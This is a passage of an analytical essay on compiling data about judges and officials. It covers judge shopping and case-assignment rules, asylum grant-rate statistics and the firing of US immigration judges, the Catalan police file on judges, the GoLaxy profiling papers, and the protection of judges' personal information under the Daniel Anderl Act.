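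The same tactic has larger consequences when one judge can block a national policy. The American Bar Association's 2023 report on judge shopping looked at eighteen challenges to federal policy. Seven were filed in divisions with one judge and eight in divisions with two. CBS News' *The courts where nationwide injunctions are originating* found that opponents of the Biden administration often sued in small Texas courthouses, including one in Amarillo, where Judge Kacsmaryk is the only federal district judge. Opponents of President Trump have also looked for friendly courts, but mostly larger ones, where they can't be as sure which judge they will get.

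People don't need software to learn how the only judge in Amarillo tends to rule, so a French-style ban on analysing judges would have done little to stop these suits. Analytics matter more in less famous courts. Pre/Dicta can compare several districts before a plaintiff files and recommend the one with the best odds, and Rabinowitz lists choosing "more favorable venues" as one of its benefits in Above the Law's *3 Questions For A Legal Tech Founder And Handicapper (Part I)*.

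### The American policy on random assignment

In March 2024 the Judicial Conference, which makes policy for the federal courts, said that courts should draw judges at random from the whole district for civil suits that seek to block or compel state or federal action (U.S. Courts, *Conference Acts to Promote Random Case Assignment*, 2024). It reasoned that having a local judge matters less when the ruling will affect an entire state or country.

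The policy is advisory. The Judicial Conference's *Guidance for Civil Case Assignment in District Courts* (2024) says that courts "should" follow it but recognises that federal law lets each court divide up its own work. The guidance also addresses some ways of evading the policy. For example, a plaintiff might file a modest local claim, get the desired judge and then ask for a nationwide order, so the guidance suggests randomly reassigning such cases if the change comes early. Patent cases fall under the general guidance, which tells courts to avoid predictable assignments, but the specific policy on statewide and nationwide orders doesn't cover a typical patent dispute between two companies. The guidance doesn't apply to criminal cases.

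The Northern District of Texas, which includes Amarillo, declined to change its system. Its chief judge at the time, David Godbey, wrote that this was the judges' consensus (WHDH, *Texas federal court district rebuffs effort to curb judge shopping tactic*). Brookings' *Effort to curb judge-shopping at the federal courts explained* (2024) predicted that change would come from individual courts instead of a national rule. By November, officials had privately signalled that they would not pursue a binding rule, according to a Republican congressman and a second source in Bloomberg Government's *Judiciary Drops Push to Curb Judge Shopping After GOP Backlash* (2024).

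CBS News reported in 2025 that almost every district had followed the advice anyway, and the law professor Steve Vladeck named Northern Texas as the one real holdout. Judge assignments have become more predictable in parts of that district. Bloomberg Law's *Sole Judge to Hear All Cases in Three North Texas Divisions* (2025) describes an order that gave Judge Wes Hendrix every case in Lubbock, Abilene and San Angelo. In Dallas, by contrast, the district court's *Special Order No. 3-359* (2026) sets up a random draw in which no judge gets more than 12 per cent of civil cases and Chief Judge Reed O'Connor gets 5 per cent. A plaintiff who wants a particular judge can avoid the draw by filing in one of the smaller cities.

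The dispute continued in 2026. In September, KERA News' *Fort Worth-based Chief Judge Reed O’Connor can heavily influence some federal policy* (2026) covered O'Connor's influence. Fanone (2026), in *Trump’s DOJ Lost in Five Cities*, a partisan newsletter, relays New York Times reporting that the Justice Department has been steering important cases to the district. Law360's *FTC Gender Care Suit Sparks Latest Judge-Shopping Debate* reports similar concerns about the FTC, which sued a transgender health organisation in a conservative-friendly Texas district. The government has more lawyers and more choice of courts than almost any other litigant, so it may gain the most from a predictable judge. A Republican senator has proposed a bill to curb judge shopping, but Law360's *GOP Bill To Curb Judge Shopping May Have Limited Effect* found that court observers expected little from it.

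Senator McConnell (2025) makes a reasonable case for single-judge divisions in *Single-Minded Criticism of Single-Judge Divisions*. He argues that thinly populated areas need a nearby court but don't have enough cases for several judges. A farmer in a dispute with a local bank shouldn't have to travel across Texas. But that doesn't justify sending a challenge to national policy to the same judge, and the Judicial Conference's policy doesn't affect the farmer's case.

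Courts can also reduce what a plaintiff gains from choosing a judge. In June 2025 the Supreme Court ruled that nationwide orders must go no further than necessary to protect the parties in the case. Estreicher and Girand (2025) argue in *Nationwide Injunctions Are a Bipartisan Problem* that the ruling left significant loopholes.

All this supports regulating how courts assign cases before restricting who can study judges. Assignment rules target judge shopping directly, whether lawyers rely on gossip or buy software. But they can't stop someone from threatening a judge after a case is assigned, or from using a forecast to force a poor settlement, so those harms need other rules.

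### Who can afford a profile

Profiles can widen the gap between rich and poor litigants even when nobody can choose the judge. Pre/Dicta doesn't publish its prices. Above the Law reports that Quinn Emanuel, one of the most profitable law firms in the United States, adopted Pre/Dicta firmwide. Bob Ambrogi told The Practice that analytics tools will stay expensive for some time and put small firms, and especially people without lawyers, at a disadvantage.

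Defenders reply that well-connected lawyers always had this information. Schlegel remembers lawyers phoning friends or emailing the whole firm before a hearing to get the "low down" on a judge, but newcomers with no friends at the courthouse had nobody to call. The law professors Jena McGill and Amy Salyzyn expect analytics to become cheaper, which would let the public use it to look for bias. Some of this is already happening at Scrutinize, a non-profit that analyses judges' rulings from public data. Its founder, Oded Oren, is a former Bronx public defender featured on Seyfarth's *Pioneers and Pathfinders*.

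The reply is convincing for basic facts such as how long a judge takes or which precedents the judge cites. It is weaker for forecasts built on net worth and millions of old cases. Courthouse gossip never included that information, so these forecasts, if they work, give buyers something new.

People harmed by a forecast may never see it. Insurers use Pre/Dicta to assess claims early, and Axios suggests that such predictions could lead lawyers who are paid only if they win to file fewer suits. An injured person with a good claim and a strict judge might then be unable to find a lawyer. If the forecast is wrong, nobody will find out, because there will be no ruling to compare it with.

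### What lawyers' conduct rules allow

Most American states base their professional rules for lawyers on the American Bar Association's Model Rules, which don't prohibit a lawyer from reading a judge's past decisions, counting them or buying a forecast. The duty of competence arguably encourages this, and Ambrogi has suggested that a litigator who ignores analytics could be committing malpractice. That seems too strong for a forecast whose accuracy nobody outside the company selling it has checked. A lawyer who relies on such a forecast still has to use independent judgement and give the client honest advice about its limits.

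A lawyer may also tailor an argument by leading with the precedents a judge prefers, but must tell the court about directly opposing authority from a higher court in the same jurisdiction if the other side has missed it. That duty applies even if the lawyer knows that the judge rarely looks beyond the briefs.

Rule 3.5 bars lawyers from trying to influence a judge by illegal means and, with limited exceptions, from contacting the judge privately about a pending case. Rule 8.4 prohibits dishonesty and conduct that harms the administration of justice. It also forbids lawyers from suggesting that they can improperly influence an official, so a lawyer may advertise knowledge of a judge's record but not a private way to win the judge over. Rule 8.2 forbids false statements about a judge's integrity if the lawyer knows they are false or recklessly ignores whether they are true, so calling a judge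 corrupt because of 20 rulings would be risky.

The Model Rules have no specific ban on judge shopping. A lawyer can generally choose among courts that have jurisdiction, so filing in Amarillo to get Judge Kacsmaryk doesn't break the rules. But a lawyer who files the same suit several times in Dallas and keeps only the copy that drew the preferred judge defeats random assignment. Courts can punish that under their own powers and the general rules on misconduct. Prosecutors have also become involved. Law360's *Ala. Judge Shopping Case Dismissed, But Docs Sealed For Year* reports the dismissal of an indictment against a lawyer in a judge-shopping case, with the motion behind the dismissal sealed for a year.

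These rules apply to lawyers, who also have to supervise their assistants and the software they use. They don't apply to a company that sells profiles, an investor who funds lawsuits or a tenant who represents herself. All three still have to obey court orders and the criminal law, but no professional body can discipline them for what they do with a judge's profile.

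## Publishing one judge's record: asylum and migration cases

Researchers compile some of the most detailed records of named judges from public rulings and court data, and publish them for free so that anyone can compare judges. Much of this work covers asylum and migration courts, because their judges decide many similar cases in which a mistake can send someone back to danger.

In July 2015 a Lebanese man asked Judge Alexander Street of Australia's Federal Circuit Court to withdraw from his case. The man had arrived on a student visa and abandoned his family's strict religion, and he feared that fundamentalists in Lebanon would make him fight in Syria. The immigration department and a tribunal had refused him protection. He wanted the court to review the tribunal's decision but had applied 14 days late.

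His main evidence of bias was a count by Victor Kline, the editor of the Federal Court Reports. Kline had gone through all of Street's judgments from the judge's appointment that January to 19 June. Street had ruled for the government in 252 of the 254 immigration cases. The government had conceded an error in one of the other two.

Street refused to withdraw or grant the extra time. In *ALA15 v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2016), three judges of the Federal Court of Australia dismissed the man's challenge and ordered him to pay costs.

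### Why 252 refusals did not prove bias

An Australian judge must withdraw if a fair-minded and properly informed member of the public might reasonably fear that the judge will not be impartial. The party who objects has to identify what might make the judge partial and explain how. Kline's count failed this test, even though the test is easier to meet than proving what a judge actually thinks.

Applicants in Street's court won about 7.7 per cent of refugee cases between 2013 and 2021. If Street's cases had carried the same odds, the probability of two or fewer wins in 254 would be less than one in a million, so chance can't explain his record. Street might instead have received weaker cases, taken a narrower view of the law, made mistakes, or closed his mind.

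The Federal Court held that an informed observer would need an analysis of the judgments themselves, since Street might have decided many or all of them on reasonable grounds. Even wrong decisions could come from "human frailty" rather than prejudgment. Kline's comparison was also poor. He had compared Street's record with the share of tribunal decisions that the courts set aside, about 12 per cent for refugee cases, but that figure came from the period before Street's appointment and included appeals to higher courts.

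One of the court's reasons applies to every prediction about an individual judge. The court agreed with an earlier judgment that people may well be able to predict from experience that one judge will imprison offenders more readily than another. According to that judgment, this predictability is why courts guard the allocation of cases so closely, but it doesn't make either judge biased. An accurate forecast of a judge's decisions is therefore not evidence that the judge has a closed mind.

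A stronger claim would require comparing Street with colleagues who received similar cases in the same months and examining the reasons in a sample of the refusals. It would also need evidence linking any errors to prejudgment, such as how he ran his hearings. In June 2015 the Federal Court had criticised him for dismissing cases at the first court date without warning the applicant, and Kline counted at least 163 judgments given at that stage. But the court treated that criticism as a reason to disregard the count, since the Lebanese man's hearing came later and Street had considered his evidence and arguments.

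Ghezelbash, Dorostkar and Walsh (2022), in *A Data Driven Approach to Evaluating and Improving Judicial Decision-Making*, describe a Canadian case in which the judge rejected a bias claim based on refusal rates but left open the possibility of a claim supported by proper statistical analysis. Such a claim has become harder to prove in Australia, where the Federal Court refused in a 2020 case, also about Street, to admit extracts from the judge's earlier decisions and the appeal rulings that criticised them. An applicant therefore has to analyse past judgments to put the statistics in context, but may be unable to use those judgments as evidence and has no obvious substitute.

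### From one judge to thirty

Cesta describes a larger count that researchers at Macquarie University produced in 2019. They found that Street had refused 830 of 844 migration applications, and that higher courts had overturned 91 of the rulings.

Reversals are better evidence than refusals, because another judge has read the reasons and found something wrong. If all 91 applicants should have won, the success rate before Street should have been about 12 per cent instead of less than 2. That is an upper estimate, because a court may reverse a ruling over an unfair hearing and the applicant may still lose the next one. The count should also be compared with how often higher courts reversed Street's colleagues.

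This time Street's own court responded, announcing that he was "receiving mentoring to assist and support him to fulfil his duties". It is unclear whether the refusals, the reversals or the press coverage prompted this. A court needs much less proof to arrange mentoring than to find bias, because the judge keeps his cases and nobody is accused of prejudgment.

Ghezelbash, Dorostkar and Walsh then compared judges across the whole court, using 6,756 refugee judgments from January 2013 to March 2021. Thirty judges had decided at least 50 cases each. Judge Vasta had ruled for one of 165 applicants, or 0.6 per cent, and Judge Jones for 23 per cent. Years of publicity had singled out Street, who had ruled for 23 of 1,144, or 2 per cent, but three judges had lower rates.

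An overall rate can also mislead the people who might want to use it. These four judges all sat mainly in Sydney:

| Judge | All applicants who won | With a lawyer | Without a lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barnes | 13.5% | 33.3% | 6.2% |
| Driver | 11.4% | 29.8% | 0.6% |
| Street | 2.0% | 3.9% | 0.8% |
| Emmett | 1.3% | 3.2% | 0.8% |

Applicants with a lawyer were nearly eight times as likely to win before Judge Driver as before Judge Street, but those without one did equally badly before both. An applicant without a lawyer who read only the first column might go to some trouble to get Judge Driver and gain nothing.

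The comparison has other weaknesses. In theory the court allocates refugee cases at random among a panel of specialists, but the head of the court has broad discretion. The data also leave out cases in which the government conceded, because these usually end without a published judgment. Of the 88 successful challenges to one tribunal's decisions in 2017–18, 62 ended that way. If the government concedes more readily before some judges than others, comparing the published rates is misleading. Ghezelbash and colleagues describe their work as regression analysis, but each test they report relates only two factors, so none compares judges while allowing for lawyers, location and type of case together.

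Errors in such data can affect a single named judge. Ghezelbash and colleagues' program looked for information under standard headings, so it at first misread Judge Emmett's rulings, most of which used a different layout. An audit found the mistake, and in a second audit 99.9 per cent of the entries matched the judgments.

In its *Statement to Damien Carrick, ABC Law Report* (2022), the Federal Circuit and Family Court of Australia objected to the study. It argued that figures taken from the cover sheets of judgments could mislead litigants, that only the reasons explain a decision, and that anyone unhappy with a ruling can appeal. The first two points are fair, but the third is weaker because an appeal court looks at one case at a time and more than half of these applicants had no lawyer to bring an appeal.

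Counting the judgments also revealed a problem with case allocation that no appeal would have found. The court gives more cases to judges who finish them quickly. Street decided 1,000 of his 1,144 cases on the day of the hearing, and ended up with about a sixth of all the refugee judgments in the study. Any leanings he had therefore affected far more people than they would have if cases had been divided evenly.

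In the same month the government tabled the Australian Law Reform Commission's report on judicial impartiality, *Without Fear or Favour* (2022), which recommended that federal courts develop their own policy on statistics about judges' decisions. *Data and Judicial Impartiality* (Ghezelbash, Dorostkar and colleagues, 2022) quotes an example from the commission's president, Justice Derrington. If a judge had never found for a refugee, the head of the court might check which cases the judge had received and how the appeals had gone, then ask whether the judge had thought hard enough about possible bias. That is a sensible use of a figure like 252 out of 254. The same use would be harder to justify for the judge in the Menzies Research Centre's *Record keeping* who found for trade unions in 10 of 11 cases, which the centre calls a very small sample.

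### Grant rates in American immigration courts

Publishing an individual judge's asylum record is routine in the United States. TRAC, a research centre at Syracuse University, uses government records to publish how often each immigration judge grants asylum. Applicants, lawyers and journalists use it to look up judges, and researchers have built forecasting models from similar data.

Judges in the same court can grant asylum at very different rates. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), the law professors Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag found that Colombians in Miami had a 5 per cent chance of asylum before one judge and an 88 per cent chance before another in the same building. Comparing people of one nationality in one court removes much of the variation in cases and local conditions, and the remaining differences between claims are very unlikely to explain so large a gap.

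American immigration judges have much less protection than Street did. In Australia, a federal judge can be removed only if both houses of parliament request it for proved misbehaviour or incapacity. Ordinary American federal judges serve for life unless Congress impeaches and removes them. Immigration judges, by contrast, are Justice Department employees. The attorney general appoints them and can overrule their decisions, and new judges spend two years on probation. In practice their jobs used to be safe, as Arwen Swink, a former judge in San Francisco, recalled.

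### The dismissals of 2025 and 2026

The department fired Swink in December 2025. Mathur and Bustillo (2026), in *U.S. has a quarter fewer immigration judges*, count 726 permanent immigration judges, including supervisors, in early February 2025 and 553 a year later, even after new hiring. By then the department had fired nearly 100, and dozens more had retired or resigned. The first judge fired was Tania Nemer in Cleveland, whom officials escorted from the building in the middle of a hearing. By the spring of 2026, the number fired had passed 100, according to The New York Times (2026).

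Many of the dismissed judges had granted asylum unusually often. Schuettler (2025) found in *Trump Admin Fired NYC Immigration Judges With the Highest Asylum Grant Rates* that the judges fired in New York on 1 December 2025 had granted asylum 85.5 per cent of the time on average, more than 20 points above the city's earlier average. In San Francisco, according to Cottrell (2025) in *How firing 57% of the bench remade SF's immigration court*, 11 of the 12 judges fired that year had granted asylum or other relief in more than 90 per cent of cases; the national average was 45 per cent.

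Other evidence is weaker. CNN's *Inside the Trump administration's unprecedented purge of immigration judges* (2025) reports that at least 30 of the fired judges had grant rates of 30 per cent or higher, but a judge could meet that threshold and still be stricter than average. San Francisco's judges should be compared with their own colleagues, because the grant rate across the city's courts was high, at 71 per cent according to ABA Journal's *Trump administration fires immigration judges*. Of the first seven judges fired there, five granted relief more often than their colleagues, but one had the lowest rate in the court.

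Part of the pattern could have arisen without anyone looking at grant rates. The department began with judges on probation, most of whom had joined under President Biden. If recent recruits granted asylum more often than longer-serving colleagues, firing recruits would remove judges with higher grant rates. This explanation fits the later dismissals less well, because by the end of 2025 the department was also firing judges who had completed their probation. Officials may also have fired judges because of their earlier careers, for example as lawyers for immigrants.

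The department had made clear that it considered leniency a problem. According to the Miami Herald, one of its memos accused some judges of tolerating bias "in favor of an alien" and warned that judges who favoured one side could face discipline. San Francisco judges told Mathur and Bustillo that they had been instructed to grant asylum less often. Christopher Day, a military lawyer serving as a temporary judge, was fired after five weeks. Day had granted relief more often than other military judges, but the reason for the dismissal is unclear, according to *Reported*, the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's log of the firings.

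The government gives a different account. A Justice Department spokesperson told Mathur and Bustillo that the Biden administration had forced the courts to implement "a de facto amnesty", and that the department was restoring integrity by following the law, finishing cases on time and hiring talented lawyers. The administration has also argued that the dismissed judges were not meeting work standards. Amiena Khan, who supervised 36 judges in Manhattan until the department fired her too, says every dismissed judge she supervised was meeting their obligations. Khan has an obvious interest in the dispute, but CNN found that the department gave several of the judges no reason for their dismissal.

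On this evidence, judges who granted asylum more often were probably more likely to be dismissed. The government has criticised leniency in general but has not said that it used individual grant rates to decide whom to fire. A fair test would compare dismissed judges with those who stayed in the same court, matching them for seniority, earlier career and the president who appointed them.

Keeping the rates secret would not have protected anyone from the department, which runs the courts, holds the records and could have calculated every judge's rate itself. Secrecy would mainly have stopped journalists from noticing who was leaving.

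### Does publicity change how judges decide?

Publicity didn't eliminate the gaps between judges. The press reported Kline's count widely, but Street was still refusing more than 98 per cent of applications in the 2019 count. San Francisco's judges granted relief far more often than the national average, although anyone could look up their rates. These records give little support to the French judges' complaint that SupraLegem, the website that compared their rulings, pushed them towards the average. Still, the gaps might have been wider without publication.

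The threat of dismissal seems to have had more effect. TRAC reports that by June 2026 immigration judges were granting asylum in 5.5 per cent of cases. The departure of generous judges can explain only part of such a fall. Suppose the 726 judges of early 2025 decided equal numbers of cases and granted relief in 45 per cent of them overall. If the roughly 200 who left had granted relief in 85 per cent of their cases, the others must have granted it in about 30 per cent. Adding 400 new judges who refused everybody would still leave an overall rate of about 17 per cent.

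The judges who stayed must therefore have denied asylum more often, though changes in the law or in the applicants may explain some of the increase. Wallace (2026) concludes in *Immigration Courts Were Never Independent. Why The President Is Testing The Limits* that many of them gave in to pressure. The most direct evidence concerns two New York judges, Jem Sponzo and Kyle Dandelet. According to Taft (2026), *Trump Administration Fires Two More New York City Immigration Judges*, they had granted asylum far more often than average, but their denial rates rose after the 2024 election. The department fired them anyway in May 2026.

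Researchers have hardly tested whether judges improve when they see their own figures, but they have studied this kind of feedback in medicine. Ghezelbash and colleagues cite a 2012 review of 140 studies, which concluded that auditing health workers and telling them the results can improve their practice. They would like a similar trial with judges, comparing private feedback with publication.

A study of basketball referees gives more direct evidence of the effect of publicity. In 2007 American newspapers reported a finding by the economists Joseph Price and Justin Wolfers that professional referees called more fouls on players of a different race from their own. In a later study with Devin Pope, Price and Wolfers found that the bias had continued until the newspaper coverage and then disappeared. They thought the most likely explanation was that referees became aware of the bias and corrected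 themselves.

Judges might do the same with a bias that everyone agrees is wrong, such as treating similar applicants differently because of race. The comparison is weaker for grant rates, because the referees had a clear target of no racial difference, but nobody knows what share of asylum claims a judge ought to grant. The coverage also concerned referees as a group, so no individual had a published score. And a referee decides in a second, when a habit can take over unnoticed, while an asylum judge has time to think and must give reasons.

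### Accountability and independence

The two Colombians in Miami illustrate the case for publication. If one has a 5 per cent chance of asylum and the other has an 88 per cent chance, at least one of their judges is very probably getting many cases wrong, and people may be going back to persecution as a result. Neither applicant can discover this from their own hearing, and an appeal court that reads one file at a time may find each refusal defensible. Only a count across many cases reveals the gap. In Australia, outsiders did this counting before the courts had a policy on it. Published figures also let the public check the people who supervise judges, as the American dismissals showed.

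The case for independence is that a judge can change a grant rate without deciding any case better. A generous judge who fears a headline or dismissal can refuse the next ten borderline applicants and write plausible reasons each time. This harms the applicants but makes the judge's grant rate look better. Pressure can also move the average, so it is a poor guide to what is right. A judge who granted 30 per cent of claims in 2024 was stricter than average, but by the middle of 2026 the same judge, ruling the same way, would have looked far more lenient than average.

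Private feedback would avoid some of this. Senior judges could show a colleague the figures and ask for an explanation, as Derrington suggested. But a judge can explain away private figures, and the public can't tell whether anyone has acted on them.

The danger of publishing a judge's record depends mostly on who can punish the judge. Years of bad publicity embarrassed Street and led to his getting a mentor, but because he had secure tenure, he remained free to decide cases as he thought right. The immigration judges lacked secure tenure, and their employer had the figures before the public did. They need protection from dismissal over their rulings, which a ban on publishing grant rates would not provide.

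A fair and useful record would compare each judge with colleagues in the same court and period, separate the results for applicants with and without lawyers, and include the number of cases and the reversals on appeal. Ghezelbash and colleagues think courts should compile these records, partly because courts know about the cases that end without a published judgment. That makes sense where judges run the court, but in the American immigration system it would let the department that fires the judges decide which of their figures the public sees. Outside researchers therefore need the raw records too.

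## Secret files on officials: the Catalan police reports and the GoLaxy papers

The counts of asylum rulings use decisions that judges made in public, and the judges can read and dispute the counts. In February 2014, police in Barcelona compiled a different kind of record on 34 judges and magistrates in Catalonia whom nobody suspected of a crime. They had drawn attention with a manifesto arguing that the Spanish constitution and international law left room for the Catalan people's "right to decide".

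The European Court of Human Rights set out the facts in *M.D. and Others v. Spain* (2022). In a note of 7 February, police warned that about 25 judges were about to publish a manifesto defending a planned vote on Catalan sovereignty. About a week later, officers searched the database that holds the identity card details of all Spanish citizens. In their report of 18 February, they named the supposed main promoter and listed each judge's photograph, address and job title, and in some cases professional associations and courses attended. Some of the data concerned political views.

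Thirteen days later, the national newspaper La Razón printed the photographs under the headline "The conspiracy of the thirty-three separatist judges". The judges said the layout was meant to look like wanted posters.

They filed a criminal complaint about the leak. An investigating judge concluded that someone had committed a crime but could not tell who, and closed the case. A higher court in Madrid sent it back, partly because nobody had questioned Barcelona's senior police chief, who had ordered and received the report. The investigating judge heard other witnesses but not the chief, then closed the case again, and this time the higher court agreed.

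Spain's data protection agency found that the officers who searched the database had permission to use it, that the system required a reason for every search, and that the police had followed the security rules. Such controls can block outsiders, but they did not stop authorised officers from compiling the file.

### What the Strasbourg court decided

Twenty of the judges took Spain to the European Court of Human Rights under Article 8 of the Convention, which protects private life. The court unanimously found that both the file and the leak had violated Article 8.

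No Spanish law allowed the police to draw up a report on people who showed no sign of committing or preparing a crime. The police had also used identity card data for a purpose other than the one that justified its collection. The court therefore held that the "mere existence" of the report breached Article 8. The judges named in it did not have to prove that anyone had used it against them.

The government argued that the judges had left the private sphere by signing a public manifesto. That is a fair point about their signatures, which a newspaper can report and a party to a case about the Catalan vote might reasonably mention when asking for another judge. But signing a manifesto doesn't make a judge's address or identity card photograph public.

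Nobody disputed that the leaked photographs came from a database that only the authorities could open. Spain was therefore responsible for the disclosure and had to investigate it effectively. The court found the investigation inadequate, mainly because the police chief never gave a statement.

The ruling on the file is narrower than the phrase "mere existence" suggests. Because the report had no basis in law, the court did not consider whether it had a legitimate aim or was necessary in a democratic society. If a parliament passed a law allowing police to keep files on judges' opinions, the court would have to decide whether such files could ever be necessary. The court gives data on political opinions extra protection, so that law would probably be hard to justify, though a law on background checks for new judges would have a better chance.

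The judges lost their other claims or got no ruling on them. The court refused to consider their complaint about La Razón's use of the photographs because they had not first sued the newspaper in Spain, so it is still undecided whether the newspaper was entitled to print them. The court also saw no need to examine a separate complaint about the fairness of the Spanish proceedings.

The judges' free-speech claim failed too. Manos Limpias ("Clean Hands"), a civil servants' union, had asked the judges' disciplinary body to suspend them. That body opened proceedings, closed them without penalties, and later promoted judges who had signed. The court concluded that the authorities had not retaliated and that the proceedings had no chilling effect.

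This part of the judgment is less convincing. The judges also argued that the police file and the leak were themselves retaliation, but the court addressed only the disciplinary proceedings. Even if nobody loses a job, a judge who sees colleagues' police photographs in a national newspaper might well decide not to sign the next manifesto.

Each judge had asked for €13,500 and received €4,200, which made €84,000 in total, plus €3,993 in shared costs.

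### What the GoLaxy papers describe

In April 2025 a colleague sent Brett Goldstein, a former Pentagon official at Vanderbilt University, a link to 399 pages of documents in Mandarin. They appeared to be internal material from GoLaxy, a Beijing company that analyses public opinion (The Record, *The GoLaxy papers*). The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025) reports that the source was apparently an employee unhappy about wages and working conditions. Most of the documents are undated, and most of the dated ones are from 2020, 2022 and 2023. Goldstein studied them with Brett Benson, a political scientist who reads Mandarin, and the two have since published the archive (Goldstein and Benson, *The GoLaxy Documents*).

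The claim that GoLaxy had profiles of 117 members of the US Congress attracted the most attention in Washington. Defense One's *Documents detail China's AI-powered propaganda push* (2025) called them sitting lawmakers, while The New York Times wrote "current and former". All those listed in the GoLaxy papers were Republicans, though the Times thought GoLaxy had probably collected data on Democrats too.

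The papers contain much more about collecting data than about using it:

| Place | What the papers describe collecting | What they describe doing with it |
|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | About 180,000 Twitter accounts, searched for participants and leading voices in the debate over the 2020 security law | Spreading messages that played down opposition to the law |
| Taiwan | Maps of government institutions and their political leanings, and profiles of more than 5,000 accounts | Recommending messages to exploit political divisions before the 2024 election |
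| United States | Profiles of 117 members of Congress, and information on more than 2,000 other political and public figures | No use described |

The papers don't show how detailed the American profiles are. A "profile" could be a psychological study or a page of voting records and committee seats like the ones lobbyists keep. Former US officials told The New York Times that they had seen no evidence of GoLaxy influence operations in the United States.

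Goldstein and Benson made a bolder claim in an essay for the same newspaper, reprinted in The Salt Lake Tribune as *The era of A.I. propaganda has arrived, and America must act* (2025). They wrote that GoLaxy uses social media to build psychological profiles of people's values, beliefs, emotional tendencies and vulnerabilities, and that fake people run by AI can then start conversations designed for each target. But they acknowledged that the documents contain no examples of these conversations. Much of the material is GoLaxy's description of its own product, so it may exaggerate. In one campaign that the papers describe, GoLaxy used fake Facebook accounts to spread Elon Musk's praise of China's Covid policy, apparently with little effect.

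GoLaxy denied having a bot network or psychological profiling tools, and denied working on Hong Kong or elections. It said it was independent of any government and relied mainly on open-source data, "without specially collecting data targeting U.S. officials". That wording doesn't rule out collecting officials' data along with everyone else's. After The New York Times contacted GoLaxy, the company deleted references on its website to its national security work for the Chinese government. The deletions cast doubt on its claim of independence but don't show what data it held on Congress.

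Axios could not verify the documents, which were not yet public when it published *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025). Former US officials provided some outside support, saying that American spy agencies had information confirming GoLaxy's work with Chinese intelligence and security agencies.

Later research supports the account of data collection. The Taipei Times (2026) reported that Doublethink Lab, a Taiwanese research group, had found files on 170 Taiwanese politicians in GoLaxy's database. The files included each person's residence, education, religion and job history. The database also contained about 23 million household registration records from closed sources, roughly one for every person in Taiwan. These records are hard to reconcile with GoLaxy's defence that its data are mainly open-source.

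One project was meant to sort people in the news into groups such as "hardliner" and "friendly faction", with at least 1,000 key people in each. Another involved at least 100 virtual characters. These round minimums resemble contract terms, so they may describe what GoLaxy promised rather than what it delivered.

The evidence of use is still weak. *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026) describes GoLaxy as one of many Chinese firms that monitor and manipulate public opinion, mostly for customers at home. Researchers who examined the fake accounts in its files found that they were at an early stage and apparently not yet part of sophisticated campaigns. The company had trouble creating fake people on Facebook and was short of money. Ohlberg warns against overestimating or underestimating such firms. GoLaxy's early difficulties may not last, because generative AI has made fake people cheaper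 to create since most of the dated papers were written.

### Private lives and secrecy

Victor Kline's count of Judge Street's migration rulings covered only official acts, while the Barcelona and Taiwan files contain addresses and, in some cases, political views or religion. Such details are of little use in judging whether an official does the job properly, but they are useful to someone who wants to befriend, embarrass or frighten that official.

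The difference depends on whether a fact bears on how the official uses public power, as with a judge's health or marriage, and not on whether the fact is publicly available. A judge's shares matter if the company is a party to a case, even if only a bank knows about them. The judge's address almost never matters, though it may appear in a property register.

Keeping a file secret is a further wrong, even when every entry is accurate. People who don't know about a file can't correct it, explain it or challenge it in court. The Catalan judges could complain about the police report only because someone leaked it. If it had stayed secret, the violation would have been the same, but nobody would have brought the case. Secrecy also makes intimidation harder to prove, because a court will want to know how the file affected people who didn't know it existed.

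Some secret files are legitimate, but they come with safeguards that the Barcelona report lacked. Lawyers keep private notes on judges, but the notes lead to an argument that the judge and the other side both hear. Detectives investigating a bribe don't tell the suspect, but they need grounds for suspicion, and the defence can test their evidence if the case goes to trial.

Lobbying a senator is ordinary politics, even when the lobbyist tailors the approach to the senator's religion and old friends. The senator knows who the lobbyist works for and can discount the advice. A senator who hears from a fake constituent doesn't know who is behind the message, and may mistake a foreign government's view for that of local voters. The deception would be wrong even if the message failed to persuade and every fact in it were true.

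### Threats at home

Physical intimidation requires much less information than persuasion. On 19 July 2020 a gunman posing as a delivery driver came to the New Jersey home of Esther Salas, a federal judge, killed her 20-year-old son, Daniel Anderl, and seriously wounded her husband. According to *Judicial Security in the Data Economy* (Ciolli, 2026), the gunman was a lawyer who had apparently targeted Salas over her decisions in his lawsuit against the male-only military draft. He had found her address through online directories and did not need to predict her rulings.

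Since then, people have sent unordered pizzas to scores of judges' homes, sometimes in Daniel Anderl's name, according to ABC News' *US judges reveal panic buttons, private security in chilling new reports* (2026). A judge who receives one learns that the sender knows the address. Serious security incidents involving federal judges rose by 57 per cent in the year to September 2025. Inkstick's *What's Driving Rising Threats Against US Judges?* reports, citing a Brennan Center for Justice study, that one judge received more than 700 threatening calls and built a safe room after someone posted the floor plan of the judge's home.

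There is some evidence that fear can affect how judges decide cases. *Threats to the Independence of the Federal Judiciary* (2026), by the Rule of Law Lab and Berkeley Judicial Institute, draws on interviews with 34 federal judges. One agonised for nearly an hour over whether to make a different ruling that might spare the judge's family, then ruled as the law required. Nearly all the sitting judges in the Brennan Center's study said that threats had not affected their rulings. Both studies rely on judges' accounts of their own conduct.

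Legislators face the same danger. In June 2025 a gunman murdered Melissa Hortman, a Minnesota state representative, and her husband at home. EPIC (2025), an American privacy organisation, cites court documents showing that the man accused of the shooting had used people-search websites to find lawmakers' addresses.

### The Daniel Anderl Act

In December 2022, Congress responded to the attack on Salas's family with the Daniel Anderl Judicial Security and Privacy Act. The Act protects personal information about current and retired federal judges, their close relatives and others in their households. This includes home addresses, personal phone numbers, licence plates, full dates of birth, children's schools and routes to work.

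Ciolli explains that data brokers (companies that sell information about people they have no direct relationship with) may not knowingly trade in this information. Brokers and government agencies must take it down within 72 hours of a written request. Other people and businesses may not post it online once the judge has asked them in writing not to.

The Act states that nothing in it limits access to judges' decisions, and it exempts news, commentary and other speech on matters of public concern. A researcher can still count a federal judge's rulings, rank the judge against colleagues and predict the next decision. The French ban outlaws those activities but does not cover judges' addresses. If the main fear is violence, as it is for some French judges, the American approach addresses the problem much more directly.

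The public-concern exemption matters because the list of protected information is broad and includes the name of a relative's employer, unless that is a government agency. A watchdog would need the exemption to report that a judge's spouse works for a company with a case before the judge. Fix the Court, a group that campaigns for stricter judicial ethics, feared that the law would lead journalists and non-profits to censor themselves.

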